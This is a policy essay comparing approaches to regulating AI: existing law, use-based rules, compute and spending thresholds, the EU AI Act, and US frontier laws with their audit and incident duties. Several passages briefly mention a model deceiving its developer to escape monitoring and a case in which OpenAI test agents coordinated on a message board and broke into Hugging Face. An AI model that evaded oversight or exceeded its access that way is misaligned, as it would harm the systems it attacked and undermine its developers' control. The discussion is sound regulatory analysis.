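Most opponents of distinct oversight accept that people will misuse AI, and some want governments to spend much more on defences against hacking and disease. But they oppose a special regime for AI systems or the companies that build them. They argue that existing law covers the harmful acts, that rules should govern how people use AI, and that nobody knows how large the risk is. They also expect that a new regulator would end up protecting large firms, that politicians would abuse any power to block models, and that a body charged with preventing harm would undervalue AI's benefits.

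### Laws against the harmful acts

Fraud and building a biological weapon are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers general laws like these because they deal with the harm and the person who did it, whatever the technology. It points out that American courts have used ordinary standards of professional conduct to punish lawyers whose filings contained material made up by AI. Clearwater's *No new acronyms required* makes the same case to companies that use AI, arguing that laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and cybersecurity already apply to it.

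The general form of this objection dates from the early internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a US appeals judge, addressed a conference of lawyers who hoped to develop a law of cyberspace. He recalled a dean of the University of Chicago Law School who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read them all would learn little about contracts, licensing or accidents. The student would do better to study those subjects in general and then apply them to horses. Easterbrook likewise wanted lawmakers to work out sound rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks. He also thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong, and expected his own knowledge to be out of date within five years, if not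 five months.

Where nobody knew the best rule, he wanted legislators to define property rights clearly and let people bargain, as authors and readers would over copying. That is sensible for copyright, because both sides can bargain, but it does not work for an epidemic, whose future victims cannot negotiate with an AI developer.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that people could learn something general about regulation from the internet. He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the software. In his example, laws and norms can keep shops from selling pornography to children because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. Websites in the 1990s couldn't detect this, so the same law would have protected children much less online. Legislators could respond by changing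 the law or by pushing for changes to the software, which people had designed and could redesign.

Laws against biological weapons have similarly worked in part because the weapons are hard to make. If an AI model makes them easier to make, the same laws protect people less. Lawmakers then have to decide whether to restore that difficulty by restricting the model or something else, such as the sale of synthetic DNA. Lessig's reply is a good argument for new rules when a technology removes a constraint that the old ones relied on, but it does not show that the new rules need a new regulator.

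Some defenders of existing law also document how poorly it can fit AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the White House science office that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms from AI. In the same submission, ICLE objected that aviation rules require pilots to have a medical certificate and that a car safety standard requires a foot-operated brake. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to seek public comment and still had not decided when the company withdrew the request in 2020. If old rules can obstruct safe uses of AI because they assume a human operator, they can also fail to cover dangerous uses for the same reason.

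Authorities also enforce general laws mostly after harm has occurred, against someone they can find who fears punishment. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski's Lawfare summary of her work, adds that some AI harms are still only risks, so a court has little to judge.

### Rules for the use

The same AI model may discriminate when ranking job applicants, leak a law firm's secrets, write an unsuitable children's story or produce code with security holes. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that a rule covering all these uses can refer only to what they have in common, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Those are easy to measure but are poor guides to the harm in any particular use. The resulting rules are broad and shallow, so Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their effects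 instead. Clearwater expects responsibility to move the same way, towards the organisations that decide how and where to use AI.

This argument is convincing for hiring or lending, where the user is a known organisation with records to inspect. It is much less convincing for attacks, because someone planning one will not carry out a risk assessment first. The developer may then be one of the few lawful businesses involved. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this, because they want regulators to look at the whole chain of events behind a harm and would accept technical thresholds if lawmakers used them sparingly. But rules for customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which came from OpenAI's own testing.

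### Acting on a guess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the odds of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from past records, as insurers do for car accidents, or from known rules, as poker players do. They add that forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that, on principle, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

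ICLE uses the uncertainty to make an economic argument for waiting. Adopting a rule early, when it is hard to repeal, gives up the chance to learn first. Economists call the value of that chance "option value". Suppose such a rule would cost society $2 billion a year for ten years. There is a 25% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, it would do $10 billion of harm a year without the rule and none with it. After one year, everyone will know whether it is dangerous.

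| Policy | Net benefit if dangerous | Net benefit if safe | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | $80 billion | −$20 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt the rule only if needed | $72 billion | $0 | $18 billion |
| Adopt the rule now, repeal it after a year if not needed | $80 billion | −$2 billion | $18.5 billion |

Waiting is much better than adopting a permanent rule, but adopting a rule that lawmakers can repeal is slightly better than waiting. This is a good reason to include expiry dates, which ICLE itself recommends for future AI rules. However, all the gains from flexibility depend on learning within the year whether the technology is dangerous. If catastrophes are rare, the first year would probably pass without one even if it were. Lawmakers who waited would then face almost the same odds as before, and adopting the permanent rule a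 year late would be worth about $4.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

ICLE's precedent for waiting is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight. It barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making certain safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, so that the industry could gain experience first. Passengers had to receive written warnings and give their consent. But the agency could still license launches and enforce safety standards to protect the general public. People exposed to a societal-scale risk are more like the public on the ground than the passengers, who had accepted the risk.

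Waiting also has a drawback that the table omits, which is that a fast-moving industry may keep changing while regulators learn. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) describes the choice as acting early on speculation or waiting until everything is clear, by which time it is too late.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but slowly, and with people still in control. They recommend policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. These include early warning systems, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They also favour competition and open models, but admit that both would make a superintelligent AI harder to control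 if their view of the technology turned out to be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run them. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect a large part of the economy, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on restriction would also be badly prepared if a restricted model leaked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioweapons are a real danger, but argue that controls on materials and equipment will stop an attacker whether he got his information from a chatbot or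 the internet.

Their position leaves room for a good deal of regulation. They want transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and they think the erosion of social trust and the decline of democracy deserve more attention than AI catastrophes. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

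The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger, because AI models develop abilities that even their makers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argued that AI will change the labour market slowly because companies take a long time to reorganise their work. Attackers do not face this delay, so the pair's case on safety depends on whether new abilities help attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

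On hacking, the later essay is more cautious than the earlier one. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless this changed. In 2026 they still note that such tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download. But they concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also see some value in voluntary evaluations before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that restriction can gain more than a few months before others catch up.

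A few months would be valuable if someone used them to secure hospital computers, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few companies takes only an order from the president. A legislator who agrees with them about the best policy may therefore still want some restrictions until the defences exist.

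### Protecting large firms

Much of the cost of complying with a safety regime is the same for every firm. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily pay $20 million, but one with $10 million cannot. ICLE argues that such costs keep new competitors out. Large firms also employ the lobbyists and many of the experts, so the regulator may come to see problems their way, which political scientists call capture. Easterbrook pointed to the influence of interest groups on copyright law, which has a special provision for agricultural fairs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety may suffer too, because if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers will have the deep access needed to study them.

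ICLE cites another think tank's estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost firms more than $1 trillion over a decade, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. But most of that cost comes from dealing with many sets of rules at once, so the estimate is better evidence for a single national regime than against one.

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, although a growing company will face a sudden rise in costs when it crosses the threshold. Capture is harder to prevent, but it is not unique to new regulators. Kaminski sees a risk of it wherever officials work closely with industry to keep rules up to date. She also criticises the draft of the EU AI Act, which built on product law, for leaving contested policy choices to private standards bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor would spread authority among several regulators, ideally with some competition between them. That would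 make capture harder but could leave gaps in responsibility.

### Political control over releases

In 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos, a model whose abilities appeared to matter for national security. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to do this and no set threshold for intervening. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its already difficult relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

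Opponents of distinct oversight fear that a government would use it to favour friendly companies and punish critics in the name of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of predicted harm, burdens companies that would not commit the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They also expect the restrictions to grow. A government trying to keep an AI capability scarce would have to control open-weight models and online access to capable models, and might then want a say over what researchers publish. They therefore ask advocates of restriction to state where the restrictions would end.

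Transformer draws the opposite lesson from Mythos, that officials improvise when there is no proper regulation. A statute could set thresholds, require written reasons and let a company appeal to a court. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would make the government persuade a federal judge before blocking a model.

The legislative process can also narrow a power before anyone uses it. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime. A good AI statute would not stop a president from informally pressuring companies, but it would give a company that refused a much stronger legal position. A badly drafted one could make the pressure more effective by adding formal penalties.

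### Counting only the harm

Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of encryption to show what a society can lose when officials judge a technology mainly by its misuse. In the 1990s the US government worried that encryption would help criminals hide their messages. It restricted exports, proposed giving itself a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later government decisions reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

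A regulator charged only with preventing harm would have a strong incentive to block too many models. People would blame it if it approved a model that later helped an attacker, but if it blocked a model that would have sped up research on a disease, the patients who might have benefited would never know. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has suggested the FDA as a parallel for AI. In *AI 167 The Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes catastrophic risk from AI very seriously, called this the worst option for anyone not trying to strangle or pause AI development.

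The legislature can tell a regulator to weigh benefits as well as risks, as the FDA does when it approves a drug. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody can reliably estimate the value of undiscovered uses. The regulator could preserve some of the benefits by letting defenders use a model before the public does. A hospital's security staff could then fix flaws while attackers still had limited access.

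### The policy baggage of risk regulation

Kaminski is more worried about regulators who permit too much. The two fears are compatible because they concern different defaults. The FDA keeps a drug off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe enough. Lawmakers usually propose lighter rules for AI, assuming that people will use it and trying to reduce the damage.

Kaminski uses the term "policy baggage" for the known faults that lawmakers take on when they borrow risk regulation from other fields. These faults include assuming that people will use the technology and having difficulty dealing with harms that are hard to quantify. She cites a criticism of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for refusing to consider terrorist attacks on the grounds that it could not quantify the risk. An AI regulator that did the same would ignore some of the main dangers it was meant to prevent.

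Numbers can also conceal political choices. American regulators once chose a factor of one hundred to apply the results of animal tests on cancer-causing substances in food to people. The figure looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how cautious to be. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls such cases a "science charade". They weaken democratic control, because voters and legislators seldom challenge a decision they take for a measurement. A regulator that set a level of computing power above which models needed approval could easily present a political choice as a technical one.

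Risk regulation rarely compensates victims when it fails. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about what went wrong, and the rules can become outdated.

A product safety authority can have all these faults as easily as a new AI agency, so they do not show which should be in charge. Kaminski herself wants regulators to go beyond light-touch rules and use a wider range of tools. Some of her concerns would be easier to address if people could still sue after a regulator had approved a system, and Sharkey's proposal is designed to allow such lawsuits.

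### Approval before sale and lawsuits afterwards

Sharkey takes a middle position and would extend product law to cover AI. An agency would examine high-risk systems before sale, as the FDA does for drugs and medical devices, and injured people could sue afterwards. The lawsuits would reveal dangers the agency had missed, and it could then tighten its requirements. Even a well-established regulator like the FDA needs this help, because it has some 11,000 drugs to monitor and knows less about them than their manufacturers do. Until an approval system for AI exists, Sharkey would use liability to encourage safer design and to gather the evidence that later rules will need.

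But approval can take away the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued a manufacturer under state law after its balloon catheter burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the catheter after a full review barred most such claims. A federal statute forbids states to add safety requirements for medical devices, and the Court counted the duties that state courts enforce through lawsuits as such requirements.

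Many devices reach the market by an easier route, which only requires the manufacturer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, a summary of a later article by Sharkey, explains that these manufacturers do not get the same immunity, because the FDA has not fully reviewed their devices' safety.

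Device makers therefore accept a demanding examination in return for protection from most lawsuits. This can be fair to patients if the examination is good, but those injured by something it missed may get nothing. The law could require the examination without granting the protection. Congress wrote no equivalent clause for prescription drugs, and patients can still sue the makers of brand-name drugs over inadequate warnings. The worst outcome for AI would be a law that required an examination no more thorough than the easier route but gave developers the immunity that comes with the full review.

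Sharkey proposes that the judge ask whether the claimant has evidence of a risk the agency did not consider when it approved the product. If so, the claim can go ahead. The developer would be protected only against claims about risks the agency had already weighed.

### A model with no single use to approve

When the FDA reviews software that reads chest scans, it knows what the software is for, what images it will receive and what counts as a mistake. Wang and colleagues explain that this makes such systems relatively easy to evaluate and lets other testers reproduce the results. A general-purpose model has no such defined task, so an agency asked to approve one would first have to decide what it was approving.

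An agency could approve each use of AI separately, such as reading scans or recommending doses. This would work well for hospitals. According to ICLE, the FDA already lets manufacturers describe in advance which changes they plan to make to software after approval and how they will check them. But nobody would apply for permission to spread false rumours about polling stations or to design a pathogen, so the agency would never review the most dangerous uses.

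The agency could instead approve the model as a whole. It would then face Leicht's trade-off between helpful and criminal uses, with little idea how common either would be. Its decision would be open to Kaminski's criticism that officials present political choices as technical ones.

A more practical approach would be for the agency to test the model for a few grave dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and approve it if it passed. The agency would be examining the model's abilities regardless of what the developer was selling it for. Lawmakers could call this product approval and assign it to an existing agency, but in substance it would be distinct oversight.

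Sharkey's test for lawsuits would also be harder to apply. If the agency had tested only whether a model helps with pathogens, a patient harmed by a wrong dose could sue, because the agency had never considered that risk. But suppose a criminal got help with a pathogen by a method the testers had not tried. The developer would argue that the agency had considered biological misuse, and the victims would argue that it had not considered this method. The outcome could depend on how precisely the agency had recorded its tests.

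Courts can handle a model's many uses better in lawsuits, because they only have to consider the use that caused the injury. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company had added to its turbines. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn people or add safeguards once it learns that users are adapting the product to make sexual images of children.

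But lawsuits are little use against a distorted election or an epidemic that costs more than the developer is worth. For these harms, Sharkey's proposal depends mainly on approval before release, the part that is hardest to apply to a general-purpose model.

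## Regulating the use, the model or the developer

Every duty in an AI law, such as publishing a safety plan or waiting for approval, needs a trigger, the fact that brings someone under the rule. Lawmakers can base the trigger on what people do with an AI system, a property of the model inside it, or the size of the company that built it. The trigger determines which harms the law can reach, but not how strict the law is, since a mild law and a severe one can share the same trigger.

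### Listed uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classifies others as "high-risk". An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The list covers systems that rank job applicants and systems intended to influence how people vote, but not campaign tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassers' routes. AI that serves as a safety component in products like toys and lifts can also be high-risk.

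Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system follows much the same steps as the maker of a toaster, from stating an intended purpose to adding the CE mark. For most listed uses, the maker itself checks that the system meets the requirements. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its hard law surrounds softer technical standards that private bodies write. They think this threatens both the substance of the rules and their legitimacy.

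They also point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, although concern for fundamental rights was a large part of its stated motive. Under EU data protection law, a person can complain to an authority and sue it if its answer is unsatisfactory, whereas the AI Act's institutions deal with products on a market. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have described the Act as a medley of product safety and fundamental rights, two bodies of law that do not combine easily. Engineers cannot test whether a hiring system respects human dignity in the way they can test whether a casing overheats.

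Like other rules on use, the list can restrain banks, employers and public authorities, but not someone making a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it is also poorly suited to dangers that arise while a developer is training a model. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users probably won't notice, and they may be the people it deceives.

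Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can cost more than rules on developers because they cover so many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or other important services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform uses an algorithm to select who sees the advert. The EU list also includes targeted job advertisements, but the maker of the tool has to do most of the work.

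### Training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate a model regardless of its use need a property they can measure, and they have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the American laws start at 10²⁶, so this model would fall under the EU rules but not the American ones.

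Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it was always a proxy for danger. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research had shown that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose the figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

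Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It does better when it has more time to do this, but that computing happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Other developers soon adopted the same approach.

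Training compute has also become harder to count. Developers used to spend about 99% of it on the initial run, in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share spent on later training at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. The American laws now count later training too, but they don't make clear whether to count the compute a large model uses to write training examples for a small one. They also don't add up the compute of dozens of small models working as a team.

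Computing keeps getting cheaper, so more and more ordinary models will cross any fixed threshold based on computing power. Such a threshold can cover large models that pose little danger while missing smaller ones that pose more.

The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can try to show that it poses no such risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, is less flexible because it would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The same section would require the under secretary to set thresholds that include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms made a smaller model dangerous, the under secretary could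 not lower the threshold to include its developer, and Congress would have to amend the law.

Lawmakers could have dangerous abilities themselves trigger regulation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that regulators keep adjusting the compute threshold and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. That is a serious problem while developers still do most of the testing.

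### The second layer of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and designed it around systems with an intended purpose. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as a departure from the product safety framework. Every developer of such a model must prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

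These models need no CE mark. The Commission's AI Office supervises them, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, public security or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale through the many products built on a model. Although the Act is a product safety law, it already oversees these models separately, with distinct duties, a different supervisor and a broaderidea of harm. As in other product law, the main duties still depend on the developer placing the model on the market.

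A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved in August 2025. The Code serves roughly the same purpose for these models as a harmonised standard does for an ordinary product such as a toaster. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must satisfy the Act in some other way.

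The EU has phased in the AI Act's duties, and in 2026 it postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including tools meant to influence votes | December 2027 |
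| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore already act against the developer of a model that is good at manipulating voters, but the high-risk duties for a campaign tool built on that model do not apply until December 2027.

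### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make regulation depend on the company developing the AI. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they leave open whether the duties should be light, such as publishing test results, or as heavy as those on nuclear power stations.

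Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker seldom does anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so American law regulates many financial firms themselves, with duties that depend on their size. Similarly, people keep inventing ways around an AI model's safeguards, and the model stays safe only as long as its developer keeps up with them.

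Rules that apply to each model separately would probably miss dangers that have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own models. A hostile employee could sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety, or the developer could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, if one can act on its own and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

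Regulating the company also avoids having to define when an adjusted model counts as new. A law that requires a report on each new model needs such a definition, because developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It would also report big decisions between those reports, whether it calls them releases or updates. These duties would cover models still in testing, such as the one mainly responsible in the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI never intended to release.

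A developer could try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right not to worry much about this, because banking and labour law already treat companies split up this way as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. If a firm with a budget of $50 million could train a model that helped people make biological weapons, their rule would not cover it. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in defences. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains a similar warning that models from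 smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Spending is also an imperfect proxy for capability, because a wasteful developer reaches a spending threshold before an efficient one, whatever their models can do. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, rules that bind the developer don't control the people who run copies. Rules triggered by the company therefore work well for supervising the leading laboratories but poorly for stopping a particular capability from spreading.

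### Three state laws and a federal bill

The American frontier AI laws regulate according to both the model and the developer. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties depend on the developer's size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar. The FRONTIER Act borrows much from these state laws, but it was still in a House committee in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

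| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size that brings heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| What developers publish | Safety plan; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Same as Illinois |
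| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the very largest |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit 2028 | Not law |

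The safety plan, or "frontier AI framework", explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if one is, and how it protects the model from theft. Only the larger developers have to write one. All developers above the compute line must publish a report when they release a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions.

The state laws measure a developer's size by revenue, and the FRONTIER Act partly does too. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would therefore not count as large under any of the four. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety plan, and it would never have to publish a model report if it never released a model. Yet harm can begin before a laboratory sells anything. ARI's blueprint avoids this problem by measuring spending on training, with a threshold of $100 million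 a year, and so does Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is 0.005% of that revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation lasting 100 days could cost the company $100 million, and an EU fine could reach $600 million. The state penalties may still hurt a company's reputation, but they are too small to give it a financial reason to change a release date.

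The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach would not have met that test. It might have qualified under a separate provision for models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

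Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control of a frontier model counts as an incident, and the developer has 72 hours to report it from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident has occurred. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board on 27 June. If the model was above the compute threshold, a regulator could have argued that OpenAI had to report to it by the end of June, before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

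The FRONTIER Act would also ban states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this ban. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI. ARI would instead make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

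### Who checks the safety plan

An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan or whether the plan was good enough. Illinois mainly requires the first kind of audit, so a company that faithfully carries out a vague plan could do well. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It sees unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid it to copy them or take notes.

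In 2025, California's SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 because of opposition concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The revenue threshold for a large developer also rose from $100 million to $500 million.

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verifier, a private organisation that the under secretary licenses. The verifier would judge whether the developer's plan and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could order the developer to suspend work on the model or its use. Such an order would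 lapse after 45 days if provisional or 90 if final, and the developer could challenge it in court. Violating the order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier must at least consider both. But someone has to compare the value of, say, faster drug research with a small chance of an epidemic, and the bill gives much of that work to a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. This is a clear example of what Kaminski criticises, a political choice presented as a technical finding. ARI would let private verifiers check whether a company follows its plan, but would never let them judge whether the plan is adequate.

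Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He expects competing verifiers to improve their methods as the technology changes. Verifiers would also risk losing their licences. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

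Competition can also encourage verifiers to be lenient. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. ARI proposes beginning with government examiners. Later, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, and in the final phase the government would assign one of the two verifiers. This would be slower and more expensive for the government, but developers could no longer choose only lenient verifiers.

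A more immediate problem is that hardly anyone is qualified to do the work. ARI says no healthy market of verifiers exists. Latham & Watkins says traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The bill gives developers a year to hire a verifier after the government first licenses one with capacity to take on the work, so the duty would never begin if no such verifier appeared.

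### What counts as a catastrophe

The American laws direct all this planning and auditing at "catastrophic risk". In Illinois, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

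- provides "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Latham & Watkins find the definitions in California and New York consistent with this one. The FRONTIER Act keeps the same figures but adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". An earlier federal draft from June 2026 also set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It listed similar causes: helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying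 out a cyberattack, or harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight.

An engineered epidemic would easily meet these definitions. Suppose someone uses a model to send voters millions of false messages saying that their polling station has closed, and this changes the result of a national election. Nobody dies, no property is damaged, and helping a person deceive voters is not one of the listed causes. If the messages led to riots in which 60 people were badly hurt, the number of injuries would be high enough, but the cause would still not be on the list.

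An AI agent that hacked into a voter register on its own initiative would meet the causal part of the definition, because the FRONTIER Act lists cyberattacks. Deleting the register would cause chaos, but probably not a billion dollars of property damage. The Act counts intangible property, which might include data, but excludes falls in the value of shares. An attack on an election could meet the definition only if it also caused mass injury or property damage on that scale, because the definition doesn't count damage to the election itself.

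A company can comply fully with an American frontier AI law without testing whether its model is good at deceiving voters, because the law defines harm narrowly, in terms of deaths and financial losses. Some lawmakers may prefer a narrow definition because these harms are relatively easy to count and it keeps safety officials out of disputes over political speech.

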